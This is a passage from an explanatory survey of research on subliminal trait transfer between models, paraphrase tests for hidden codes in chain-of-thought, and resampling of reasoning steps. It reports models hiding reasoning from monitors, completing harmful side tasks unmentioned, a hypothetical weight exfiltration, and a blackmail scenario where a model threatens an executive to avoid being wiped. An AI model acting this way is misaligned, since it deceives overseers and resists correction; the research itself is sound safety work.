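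Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B and a teacher model with a preference for cats. The original model named cats in 3.1% of its answers, the control student in 2.9% and the teacher's student in 91.1%. The control is a form of resampling because it replaces the teacher's lists with new ones from a model without that preference. D is therefore about 88 points.

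The filter in step 3 removes some answers and leaves the others exactly as the teacher wrote them, so it is not a perturbation. It can show that the lists contain no words about cats, but not whether the student depends on something else in them.

Very little can be detected from the text of the lists alone. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's lists from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.5. A more powerful classifier might do better.

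Other kinds of text can pass on a preference. When Li and colleagues gave the teacher with the cat preference gibberish prompts instead of number sequences, its student named cats in 63.1% of answers. When the prompts were medical questions, the figure was 34.3%.

### Training as the reader

The reader in these experiments is a training process that goes through the lists in small batches. After each batch, it slightly adjusts the student's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. If most adjustments shift the student very slightly towards preferring cats, these shifts add up over thousands of lists, while the unrelated changes mostly cancel out. Deleting any single list would hardly change the student, so a test that edits one example at a time would miss the dependency, however strong it was.

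Cloud and colleagues also showed the same lists to the model in a prompt instead of training it on them. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that the model couldn't identify the teacher's favourite animal this way, even with hundreds or thousands of examples. The lists may still have affected the model, but it clearly picked up much less from reading them than from training on them.

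Each measurement now requires a training run, which makes it easy to overstate the sample size. Two thousand answers from one student describe that student precisely, but another set of lists from the same teacher might have produced a student that behaves differently. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the random seed used to generate the lists mattered much more than the seed used in training. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained five students per trait, but all five used the same 10,000 lists, so their error bars leave out the larger source of variation. That variation may help explain some odd results, such as Qwen naming elephants, dogs and tigers less often after training on lists from teachers that favored them.

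False alarms are also possible, because training on almost any data can shift a model's favourite animal. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* proposes training one student for each of several traits, then measuring every trait in every student. The change in trait j in student i is

$$s_{ij} = \mu + r_i + c_j + \gamma\,[i=j] + \text{noise}$$

Here μ is the overall average, r accounts for a student that scores high on every trait, and c accounts for a trait that rises in every student. The bracket is 1 when the trait matches the student's teacher and 0 otherwise, so γ measures the transfer. Suppose that preference for dragons rises by 20 points in both a cat student and a dragon student, and preference for cats doesn't change in either. Then γ is zero, because the dragon student's rise is drift that both students share.

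### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, a student that starts from the same weights as its teacher can't move away from what the teacher learned. For a student that minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, the argument runs as follows:

1. The teacher starts from weights θ₀ and takes one small training step, Δ_T, which lowers its loss on some task.
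2. This step changes its outputs on any other input by about JΔ_T, where the matrix J describes how those outputs respond to small changes in the weights.
3. The student also starts from θ₀, so JΔ_T is exactly the gap between its outputs and the teacher's. A training step to reduce the gap moves the student's weights by $\Delta_S = \eta J^{\top}J\Delta_T$, where η is the step size.
4. The overlap between the two steps is

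$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\,\|J\Delta_T\|^2 \ge 0$$

5. Since Δ_T points towards a lower loss on the teacher's task, the student's step lowers that loss too, or at worst leaves it about the same.

The proof works for any inputs, including number lists and pure noise, but its third step requires the teacher and student to start out the same. If they started out different, the gap between them would mostly reflect differences that existed before the teacher learned anything.

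The theorem covers only one very small step, and the overlap could be too small to matter. The theorem also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed. The teacher in the owl experiment had only a system prompt and kept its original weights, so the theorem doesn't directly cover that experiment.

Cloud and colleagues illustrated the theorem with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. It has ten outputs for the digits and a few extra ones that mean nothing. The teacher trains on digits using only the ten digit outputs, but the extra outputs also change because they share the same hidden layers. The student then trains only on images of random noise and learns to copy only the extra outputs. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment and tested their students on real digits.

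| Student in Li and colleagues | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Same start as the teacher | 75.2% |
| Different start | 9.5% |
| No training | 8.4% |
| Same start, only the hidden layers train | 73.1% |
| Same start, only the extra outputs' own weights train | 8.4% |

The weights from the hidden layers to the ten digit outputs never changed in any of these students. In the student with different starting weights, those output weights were unrelated to the teacher's. Its hidden layers may have learned something useful that the output weights couldn't turn into a correct answer, so the 9.5% result doesn't prove that nothing transferred.

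Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, measured how the small effects of individual training steps add up. Their students, trained with three extra outputs, averaged 55% accuracy at recognizing digits over 100 runs. At each step, they compared the direction of the student's update with the direction that would have improved its digit recognition. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, the average was only 0.0075, but the value was positive in 78% of steps. When they removed just this overlap from the updates, accuracy fell to 10%, although the students copied the extra outputs just as well as before. This edit shows very precisely what caused the transfer, but experimenters can make it only if they already know which trait to look for.

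### Reordering, masking and rewording

Hadley and Gultepe report that shuffling the numbers within each answer stopped the preference from being passed on in Cloud and colleagues' experiments. A shuffle doesn't change how often each number occurs, so the frequencies alone were probably not enough to pass on the preference. But shuffling breaks only codes that depend on order, so the signal would survive if a teacher simply wrote 7 more often.

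Shuffled lists are also unlike anything the teacher would write. The student has to fit an arbitrary order, which could mask a weak signal that survived the shuffle. Shuffling lists with a known signal encoded in how often each number appears would show how serious this problem is.

Other researchers looked for the tokens responsible. In *Token Entanglement in Subliminal Learning*, Zur, Ying and colleagues (2025) proposed that certain numbers are tied to certain animals, so that making a model more likely to write "owl" also makes it more likely to write "087". But Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* that preferences still transferred when they left such numbers out of the training data, as Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) recount in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*.

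Schrodi and colleagues instead traced the effect to divergence tokens, which occur at the few positions where teachers with different preferences would write different next tokens. For example, an owl-loving teacher and a cat-loving one might agree on nearly every digit of a list, but at one point the first would write 4 and the second 7. When they masked these tokens, so that the student was no longer trained to predict them, the transfer disappeared, according to Nief and colleagues.

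Schrodi and colleagues also found that rewording the training text destroyed the signal. The choice of rewording model probably matters, because a model that has the trait can add a new signal. Blank and colleagues found that traits also transfer through datasets of paraphrases.

*Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, by Long and Paulo (2026), makes masking results harder to interpret. They used lists of uniformly random numbers, with no teacher. For each number, they estimated how much training on it would push Llama-3.2-1B towards or away from naming elephants as its favourite animal. When they masked the 27% of numbers with the strongest estimated push away from elephants, the student named elephants in 80% of answers, compared with 17% for the untrained model. Masking the 27% with the strongest push towards elephants lowered the rate to about zero, and masking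 numbers at random had almost no effect.

Masking can add a preference as well as remove one. If transfer disappears when an experimenter masks selected tokens, those tokens may have carried the signal, or the selection may have steered the student away from the trait. Masking the same number of random tokens doesn't distinguish between these explanations. A better control would apply the same selection rule to lists from a model without the trait.

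The influence in Long and Paulo's experiment was also spread across many numbers. They ranked the numbers by estimated influence and masked one tenth of the ranking at a time, and the elephant rate rose steadily from 1% at one end to 50% at the other. The most effective numbers differed between models, and even between training runs with a different seed or data order, so a fixed blacklist of numbers would be useless as a filter.

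### What the student copies

Blank and colleagues explain the transfer with a steering vector, a fixed set of values that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal activations. They measured the average shift that the system prompt caused in the teacher's activations. When they removed this shift while the teacher wrote its lists, leaving the prompt in place, the preference hardly transferred. Training gave ordinary students a shift in a similar direction, and undoing it removed more than half of the acquired behaviour. A constant shift in activations resembles a small change in weights, which may be why prompted teachers behave roughly as the theorem predicts.

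This account also predicts which traits fail to transfer. Qwen never named four of the 16 animals, even when Blank and colleagues added the vector directly, and students didn't acquire a preference for any of those four.

Hadley and Gultepe found less support for this account in two other models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their prompted teachers passed on preferences, but the students showed no clear shift towards the animal's vector. Hadley and Gultepe had built that vector from requests for information about the animal instead of from the teacher's prompt, so they may have looked for the wrong one. But when they trained only a steering vector on the lists, leaving the model's weights fixed, the preference didn't transfer reliably.

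Hadley and Gultepe think the signal comes from accidental connections inside the model. If it came from meaningful links, such as a cat-loving teacher writing more nines because cats proverbially have nine lives, random noise in the model's weights should weaken the transfer. When they added the same noise to teacher and student, the transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Llama.

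### A dependency between two models

If the signal consists of accidental connections, a student with different connections shouldn't be able to use it. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, draganover, Bhongade and colleagues (2025) note that number lists written by a GPT model don't pass its preferences to Qwen. The dependency is therefore specific to a particular teacher and student, and the same lists can change one model and leave another unchanged.

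Traits can sometimes pass between model families. draganover and colleagues used normal-looking answers to open-ended questions to transfer positive sentiment about subjects such as Catholicism and New York City. Ordinary prose may carry faint associations that any language model can learn, in which case the signal would lie partly in the meaning. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* also tested five versions of a small model that differed in their random seeds, and found no clear advantage when the teacher and student were the same version. Two of the five could both teach and learn the trait, and the others mostly could not.

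Even when the teacher and student start from the same model, replications have given uneven results. Van der Weijden and colleagues found strong transfer in Qwen, less in Gemma and almost none in Ministral 8B. In Qwen, the control student named Donald Trump as its favourite politician about 0.06% of the time, compared with 78% for the student of a teacher with a preference for Trump. Chess moves passed on preferences less well than numbers did. Lists of single digits worked better than lists of three-digit numbers, although the researchers had expected a smaller range of numbers to leave less room for a signal.

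Some failures to pass on a trait depend on how the experimenter trains the student. Nief and colleagues found no transfer in Llama 3.1 with 10,000 lists, while Hadley and Gultepe used 30,000 and their students named the target animal almost every time. Nief and colleagues trained most of their students with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small addition to them. The effect was strongest for additions of medium size and vanished when they trained all the weights, so they called it an artifact of LoRA. Later experiments with better-tuned learning rates and up to a million lists produced the effect with additions of every size and also when all the weights were trained.

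The prompt at test time can matter just as much. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on number lists from a teacher model that favoured wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, the student named the wolf as its favourite animal in 97.9% of answers. With Qwen's default prompt, it did so in only 0.9%, so testing with the default alone would have missed the change.

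A student that doesn't change is also only weak evidence that the lists carry no hidden signal. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that roughly recovers the teacher's system prompt from its lists, even when Llama-3 students hardly changed after training on them. Those students had no measurable dependency on the signal, but another student, or the same one trained with different settings, might pick it up.

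## Training on paraphrased reasoning, 2025 and 2026

Training a student model on another model's text can also show whether the text contains a hidden code. If a reasoning model stores intermediate results in its choice of words, a student trained on a reworded version of its chain-of-thought should do worse than one trained on the original. Anthropic has tested several of its Claude models this way since 2025. The more obvious test, rewording the text while the model is still writing, gives results that are hard to interpret.

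### Rewording during generation

In the more obvious test, the model writes a paragraph, a second model rewords it, and the first model continues from the new version. They repeat this until the first model reaches an answer. The first model never reads its own wording, so it can't decode anything it stored in that wording.

The rewording has to be frequent. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, point out that a model could work through several encoded steps between two rewordings and then state the result in plain words. The next rewording would destroy the encoded steps but keep the result, so accuracy wouldn't fall. They therefore consider rewording the whole text after every step or every few steps. This takes a lot of computation, because a language model normally reuses its saved calculations for earlier text and has to redo them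 when that text changes.

Frequent rewording also disrupts the model's work. Fabien Roger, who had estimated the limit of three bits per kilobyte with Greenblatt, tried a version of this test in exploratory runs at Anthropic. When he asked a model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks, its accuracy on competition problems from the MATH dataset fell by 7%, before a second model had reworded anything. Rewording would add unfamiliar text to the unfamiliar format, and von Recum and colleagues had found that it can also remove useful hesitation. A drop in accuracy could come from any of these effects or from the loss of a hidden code. Steady accuracy would be much easier to interpret, provided that the rewording was thorough.

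To isolate the effect of the blocks, one could first train the model on its own reasoning in blocks, with the wording unchanged, and only then start rewording. One could also train the model to solve problems while a second model keeps rewording its text. The model would then be used to the interruptions, but it might learn a code that survives that particular second model's rewording.

### Comparing two students

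Roger's alternative, published in 2025, moves the rewording into the training data:

1. Take 10,000 scratchpads, Anthropic's word for the chain-of-thought, in which an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved mathematics problems correctly.
2. Have Claude 3.5 Sonnet reword each scratchpad.
3. Train one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model on the originals and another on the rewordings. The base model has learned to predict text but has had no training in reasoning.
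4. Compare the accuracy of the two students on 1,500 sampled answers to MATH problems.

Each student writes its scratchpad without interruption, in the style it trained on, which removes most of the off-distribution problem. Infrequent rewording is also no longer a problem, because a student has to work out every step itself and can't benefit from a result that the original model reached through encoded reasoning.

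The student trained on paraphrases scored about 1.4 points lower than the student trained on the original reasoning. The second student did nearly as well as the model that wrote the reasoning, so Roger rules out the possibility that neither student had learned the code. If neither had, they would have scored the same however much the original model relied on the code.

The experiment has the same limit as Hooker and colleagues' remove-and-retrain test. It shows that a model can do without whatever the rewording removed, but not that Claude 3.7 Sonnet never used it. For example, Roger mentions that a code might have helped the original model discover good ways of reasoning during its training, and a student could then learn those from the plain text.

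In one published example, the model had correctly found that csc 330° is −2 and wrote that it wanted to double-check. The rewording replaced that remark with "This is wrong" and added labels such as "Doing substitution" before many steps. The reworded prose is heavily standardised and sometimes false, but most of the equations are nearly unchanged and in the same order. Any code hidden in the choice or order of the equations would probably have survived.

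Roger also tried cutting the scratchpads into chunks and rewording each chunk separately, with slightly different instructions, and the student did slightly worse. This may have destroyed more of a code, but it also made the style less consistent and so harder to learn. The comparison also isn't quite fair, because the main experiment discarded the roughly 10% of scratchpads whose length changed by more than a quarter in rewording, while the chunked version kept them. With four weaker base models, accuracy was much lower, and it again made little difference whether the students trained on originals or rewordings.

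Roger also tried a cruder way to damage a code, deleting words at random, with one of the weaker base models. Deleting 5% of the words lowered accuracy slightly, and deleting 20% lowered it much more. The drop did not differ significantly between the original and reworded reasoning. If a fragile code were responsible, the originals should have lost more accuracy, because rewording would already have removed part of the code. The student probably had trouble learning to reason from damaged text, although the result would be the same if rewording had left the code intact.

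Two other student models trained without reasoning, one with empty scratchpads and the other counting from 1 to 3,000 before answering. Both did poorly. On the weaker base model, counting was no better than answering immediately, so the extra tokens explain little or none of the benefit of reasoning on that model. In Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning improved scores by more than 50 points.

### How large a code could the test have missed?

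A small gap between the students doesn't mean that the code was small, because the rewording may have destroyed only part of it. Roger estimated how much this matters. Let h be the number of points that the code adds to accuracy, and f the share of the code that rewording destroys. If the loss is proportional to the damage, the gap g between the students is fh, so

$$h = \frac{g}{f} \le \frac{1.4}{0.2} = 7 \text{ points}$$

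Roger estimated the 0.2 by reading the rewordings, which seemed to have changed at least 20% of whatever might carry a code. Seven points is small compared with the 50 that reasoning adds. Roger would have been very concerned by a gap of 5 points, because by the same calculation a code could be worth up to 25 points, half the benefit of reasoning.

The calculation treats the 1.4-point gap as exact. If its standard error is 1 point, about what 1,500 paired problems gave in the earlier example with 80% accuracy, the gap could plausibly be as large as 1.4 + 1.96 ≈ 3.4 points. Dividing by 0.2 then gives a much looser limit of about 17 points, which is up to a third of the benefit of reasoning.

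The next table shows how much the results depend on the estimate of f. The last column uses the upper end of the 95% interval for the gap.

| Share of the code destroyed | Limit if the gap is exactly 1.4 points | Limit with a standard error of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14 points | 34 points |
| 20% | 7 points | 17 points |
| 50% | 2.8 points | 6.7 points |
| 100% | 1.4 points | 3.4 points |

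These limits cover only the chance variation in answers. Two students trained on the same text with different random seeds would also differ a little, so training several students of each kind would give a better estimate of the gap.

The assumption that the loss is proportional to the damage is also doubtful. Suppose the model stores every coded item in three places, and the rewording destroys 20% of the copies at random. All three copies of an item are lost in only 0.2³, or 0.8%, of cases. A gap of 1.4 points would then be compatible with a code of any size, since 1.4/0.008 is 175 points, more than the maximum of 100. If instead each problem needs ten coded items and fails if any one is missing, only 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of the calculations would survive, so a gap of 1.4 points would limit the code to about 1.6 points.

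No known part of Claude's training rewarded codes that still work after rewording, so codes that rewording breaks seem more likely to me than the triple copy would suggest.

 Ordinary writing does repeat itself, though, so a code could be redundant by accident.

Roger raises another problem with comparing the limit to the full 50 points. A few lines of visible reasoning might already provide most of that benefit. If those lines were worth 45 of the 50 points, a hidden code worth 7 could matter more than the rest of the scratchpad.

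### Could a student relearn the code?

A code hidden in the reasoning can survive paraphrasing if it is changed consistently, for example if every numbered list becomes a lettered one, because a student model can learn the new version from thousands of examples. The student trained on paraphrases would then score the same as the student trained on the original reasoning, as it would if there were no code.

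Roger replies that the rewording was meant to prevent this by standardising some features and randomising others. If every list becomes a bulleted list, or if the format is picked at random each time, the student has no link to learn. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed standardisation rules, and its word choice also varied randomly. But Roger accepts that the actual rewordings lie somewhere between a consistent translation and a complete scramble, and that it isn't clear where. Rewording a scratchpad all at once may be closer to a consistent translation than rewording it in chunks, which is a reason to take the slightly lower score for chunks seriously, even though it could have other causes.

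The rewording model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, comes from the same developer as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model under test, so it might have learned similar patterns and kept the code. Roger would be very surprised if it could recognise and preserve a code that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had developed, but would like to see the test repeated with other models. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, was hard to use because it rarely reworded such long texts when asked.

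According to Sheffield and colleagues, a weak rewording model may miss important parts of the reasoning, while a very capable one, such as a copy of the model under test, might deliberately pass on the code. Using several rewording models from different developers would make it less likely that they all preserve the same code.

They also suggest a more aggressive edit than rewording. If the reasoning contains a 20-digit number that doesn't follow from anything else in the text, the second model could replace it with a random one. That would have removed the password in Roger and Greenblatt's earlier study. But the second model might also replace a number that the reasoning needs.

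Rewording can also make text easier to learn from, which could mask the effect of losing a hidden code. *Shape of Thought*, a study of training data for reasoning, found that language models learned better from human-written solutions after another model had reworded them.

*Shape of Thought* attributes its result to the reworded solutions being closer to what the model would have written itself. Roger's originals already came from a version of the same model, so this effect was probably smaller in that experiment, and the rewording could equally have made the text harder to learn. An experimenter could measure the effect of rewording by training students on the original and reworded versions of scratchpads known to contain no code.

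### Why the model might have nothing to hide

The test used mathematics problems, which give a model little incentive to hide its reasoning. The model described earlier learned to track coin flips in a code under a monitor that penalised plain reasoning. A length limit could have a similar effect, because a code can fit more information into fewer words.

Roger replies that Anthropic can control the length of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scratchpads, so its training did involve some pressure on length. The result is evidence against the view, held by some people, that even mild pressure would produce a lot of hidden reasoning because English stores information so inefficiently. But all the scratchpads in the experiment had fairly generous length budgets, and Roger agrees that the test is worth repeating with tighter ones.

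Like any paraphrase test, this one would not detect a code in the meaning of the text. In principle, a model could use "good" to mean "bad" throughout its reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues doubt that a model would stumble on such an elaborate scheme by chance, but note that someone could build one on purpose by training a small model to turn arbitrary data into ordinary sentences that still carry the data after rewording.

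A model could also hide its reasoning more simply, without a code. The refund model might tend to refuse a certain group of customers without disclosing it. It could give a plausible reason for each refusal, such as a missing receipt, and rewording that reason would not change the decision. Roger guesses that current models do as little hidden reasoning through the meaning of their text as through its wording, but the experiment can't test this.

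Average accuracy can also hide rare behaviour. If a model used a code in only one task out of 10,000, for instance while copying its own weights to an outside server, the two students' scores would be nearly identical. Sheffield and colleagues think rewording could still help catch sabotage that has to happen often, such as subtly spoiling many research papers. A developer could give the model some tasks both with and without rewording and compare the work.

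### Use in system cards

Anthropic has repeated Roger's experiment for at least three system cards, the documents in which a developer describes a model and the tests it ran before release. Each time, it trained a base model on either original or reworded scratchpads. For the first card, on Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic used the same rewording model as Roger. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, it switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and new instructions because the old model and instructions more often repeated large chunks of the text. It kept the new version for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

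| Model under test | Rewording model | Scratchpads | Accuracy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Roger) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10,000 | MATH |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11,000 | AIME 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 11,000 | AIME 2025 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Sonnet 4 | 9,000 | Internal mathematics test |

The reason for the switch matters for the earlier results, because any code in a chunk that Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeated word for word survived completely. Roger's estimate that the rewording destroyed at least 20% may still be right, but its margin for error is smaller than it seemed.

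The two students scored about the same in all three cards. *Section 4b*, an online summary of part of the Mythos Preview card, gives the scores from its chart.

According to *Section 4b*, both students got about 86.5% of the answers right, compared with 16.3% for empty scratchpads. The students' scores differed by at most about 0.2 points, so by Roger's formula, a code would account for at most 1 point of the 70-point benefit. With a standard error of 1 point, that limit would rise to about 11 points, nearly all of it due to statistical uncertainty.

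The tests on the two Opus models were less sensitive. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition with 30 problems, and Anthropic sampled 16 answers to each, or 480 per student. If those answers were independent and about 80% were right, the standard error of the gap would be 2.6 points. A measured gap of zero would still be consistent with a true gap of about 5 points, the size Roger said would be very concerning.

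Anthropic concludes that most of the information the models use on mathematics tasks is likely understandable to people. The test is costly, according to the cards, so Anthropic ran it on scratchpads from versions of the models that had not quite finished training. It expects similar results from the final versions, because a code would probably develop gradually and most of the training had already happened. The scratchpads came from mathematics problems that the models solved without tools such as a web browser or a command line, so the results are only weak evidence about longer tasks in which a model acts on a computer.

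Sheffield and colleagues note that these experiments don't show how a finished model would respond to having its text reworded while it writes. They say it is unclear how well current models would perform under those conditions, and recommend that developers test this. Their own proposal doesn't require the test. It concerns how much step-by-step computation a model's design lets it do without writing anything readable. A developer can work that out before training a model, but can test the effects of rewording only afterwards.

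The Mythos Preview card also warns that a model that doesn't reason in code may still leave important things out of its reasoning. Anthropic tests for this by giving a model an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and telling it to complete both without alerting a monitor. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 26% of the time. Mythos Preview sometimes completed the side task while its reasoning covered only the ordinary one. In a later card, Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning. A paraphrase test can't detect this kind of omission because the reasoning contains nothing about the side task to reword.

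## Editing and resampling reasoning steps, 2025 and 2026

Training students on reworded scratchpads tests a whole body of text at once, so it can't show which sentences a finished model relies on. An experimenter can test this by editing one step of the reasoning and letting the same model continue. The simplest edit is to delete a sentence, but this often changes nothing, even when the sentence matters.

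One reason that deleting a reasoning step may not change the answer is that the model often writes the deleted content again, as Macar and colleagues found. The reasoning may also reach the answer in a second way, such as through a check that repeats a calculation by another method. Deleting either the calculation or the check then leaves the other in place.

Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, tested five open models on mathematics problems that the models usually couldn't solve without reasoning. They edited one reasoning step at a time by deleting it, replacing it with filler of the same length, having another model reword it, or replacing the model's internal activations at that step with their average from other chains of reasoning. In the vast majority of cases, none of these edits meaningfully affected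 whether the model reached the right answer. They sampled only five answers per edit, so they could have missed small effects.

The models needed some of the steps, because they failed when too many were missing. Nikankin and colleagues first cut each chain at the point where the model could already answer. They then removed steps as long as the model still answered correctly at least four times out of five. Their best method left 18% to 31% of the steps, depending on the model and dataset. Removing steps in random order left 22% to 33%, which suggests that many different small sets of steps would have been enough.

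As with whole chains, paraphrasing a single step is informative only if deleting the step does some damage, so the paraphrase result is very weak evidence about hidden codes.

### Resampling from a sentence onwards

Instead of swapping in material from other inputs, as in causal scrubbing, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, had the model write the replacement itself, along with everything after it. They used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and ten MATH problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect chain, with 144 sentences on average. They tested a sentence S as follows:

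1. Keep the text before S and have the model write the rest 100 times, starting with a replacement for S.
2. Keep the text up to and including S and have the model write the rest 100 times.
3. Compare the final answers in the two sets of runs.

If P(a) is the share of runs without S that end in answer a, and Q(a) is the share with S, the difference between the two sets is the KL divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

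It is zero when the two sets have the same mix of answers, and it grows as the mixes differ more. Bogdan and colleagues call this the resampling importance of S.

But the replacement often means the same as the original. If S contains the calculation 24 × 3 = 72, the model will nearly always write 72 again, and the two sets of runs will look alike even if everything later depends on that number. Counterfactual importance therefore uses only those runs from the first set whose replacement differs in meaning from S. Bogdan and colleagues used a second network to turn sentences into vectors, and counted two sentences as different if their similarity was below the median of 0.8.

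By this measure, the most important sentences were plans and expressions of uncertainty, including those where the model backtracks. Calculations and recalled facts mattered less. When the researchers instead interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer immediately, much as Lanham and colleagues had done, calculations had the largest effect because they change what the model can answer at that point. But an earlier plan may already have made the calculation inevitable.

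One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first worked toward an answer of 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and the zero in front of it doesn't count. The share of runs that ended correctly fell steadily between sentences 6 and 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model set out to convert the number to decimal first. Making the model answer immediately after sentence 13 doesn't reveal that sentence's effect, because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

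The pattern also appeared in a smaller model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but on the same ten problems. The estimates become noisy when fewer than about ten of the 100 replacements differ from the original. This is most likely with calculations, so their low ranking is less certain than the high ranking of plans. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't fully account for answers with several sufficient causes, or for models that correct themselves later.

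### Removing an idea until it stays away

Counterfactual importance requires only that the next sentence be different, so the model can still bring the idea back ten sentences later. Macar and colleagues extended the method to deal with this. They define the resilience of a sentence as the number of times they must resample before its content disappears from the reasoning:

1. Resample the reasoning from the sentence onwards.
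2. Search the new text for the sentence closest in meaning to the original.
3. If the two are similar enough, cut the text at that point and resample from there.
4. Repeat until nothing similar appears, and count the rounds.

They then measure the sentence's effect by comparing runs that keep it with runs in which its content never appears from that point on.

Suppose the refund model reasons before deciding, and one of its sentences is "The photo shows a cracked screen." With that sentence in place, 90 of 100 runs grant the refund. The experimenter deletes it and generates 100 new runs from that point. In 60 of them, the next sentence mentions the crack again, and 54 of these runs grant the refund. In another 36, the model starts with something else but mentions the crack later, and 32 of these grant the refund. The other four never mention the crack, and one of them grants the refund.

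The experimenter then cuts the text at each later mention of the crack and resamples, until there are 100 runs without any mention of it.

| Runs without the original sentence | Number of runs | Refunds granted | Drop from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs after one deletion | 100 | 87% | 3 points |
| Only those whose next sentence differs | 40 | 82.5% | 7.5 points |
| Runs that never mention the crack, after repeated removal | 100 | 25% | 65 points |

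Chance alone could explain the first two drops. The single deletion produced four runs without the crack, which is too few to measure anything.

Macar and colleagues applied the method to a blackmail scenario. The model plays Alex, an email assistant at a consulting firm, and reads that an executive named Kyle will wipe it at 5 p.m. Other emails reveal that Kyle is having an affair. For each of four open reasoning models, the researchers took 20 chains that led to blackmail and generated 100 runs per sentence.

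Statements that look like the motive, such as "My primary goal is survival", appeared in some of these chains but had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their absence had an effect of only 0.001 to 0.003 in KL divergence. A divergence of 0.003 would shift a yes-or-no outcome that starts at 50% by about 4 percentage points. Sentences that formed a plan had larger effects. Counterfactual importance, which doesn't require the content to stay absent, had given all types of sentence roughly equal scores.

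The researchers also inserted extra statements about survival, which hardly changed the blackmail rate. They interpret such statements as justifications that the models add after the fact, but they describe the result as a null finding and don't claim it shows that self-preservation plays no part. The emails about the wipe were still in the prompt, so a model could have acted to prevent the wipe without writing that it wanted to survive.

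The larger effect of planning sentences may be partly an artifact of the measure. When a run never includes a plan to threaten Kyle, the model has usually chosen something else, for whatever reason, so selecting runs without the plan also selects runs without blackmail. The same bias would probably exaggerate the effect of survival statements, if it affects them at all, which makes their near-zero effect more convincing.

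### Handwritten sentences and the model's own

Resampling can also insert a chosen idea in the model's own words. Macar and colleagues had the model write many candidates for the next sentence and kept those that expressed, for instance, doubt or an ethical concern. As described earlier, inserting these sentences reduced blackmail far more than inserting handwritten ones. The results were similar in a related scenario about whistleblowing.

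The table gives the share of insertions after which the model immediately carried on with its previous line of thought.

| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Resampled in place | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

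In the blackmail scenario, handwritten edits hardly changed the final blackmail rate, even though 65% of them led to an immediate change of plan, almost as many as the 67% for resampled sentences. The models must often have returned to their earlier plan, so the weak effect of handwritten edits can't be entirely due to models ignoring them.

The resampled sentences may also have had more specific content. One handwritten insertion was a general question about whether this was really the right approach. A resampled one read "However, that's speculative" and came directly after the model had considered getting Kyle's passcode through another character. That remark rejects a particular plan, so some of its advantage could come from its content rather than its naturalness. Macar and colleagues also gave an agent access to the model's word probabilities and had it choose insertions, but these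 were still less effective than resampled sentences.

The models ignored handwritten sentences least often in mathematics. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context than strategy changes do. This is mildly reassuring about earlier tests that inserted mistakes into worked solutions, but it does not support handwritten edits to a model's reasoning about decisions.

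### Backup steps

Resampling from a sentence onwards leaves the earlier text unchanged, and that text may already contain enough to reach the answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) designed a test for this in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*. They make small random changes to the numbers in a step, have the model answer immediately after it, and record the probability of the answer the full reasoning had reached. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps also changed.

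With the earlier steps intact, the test measures whether the step is necessary. With the earlier steps altered, it measures whether the step can lead the model to the original answer without their support. Suppose a model calculates that 12 × 15 is 180, then checks this by adding 150 and 30. The probabilities of the original answer might be:

| Earlier calculation | Check intact | Check altered | Difference |
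|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 95% | 94% | 1 point |
| Altered | 80% | 20% | 60 points |

The second condition shows that the check was a working backup, since it could restore the right answer when the calculation was wrong. An experimenter who tried only the first condition would conclude that the model ignored the check. Zhao and colleagues call the average size of the two differences the True-Thinking Score, which here is (0.01 + 0.60)/2 = 0.305.

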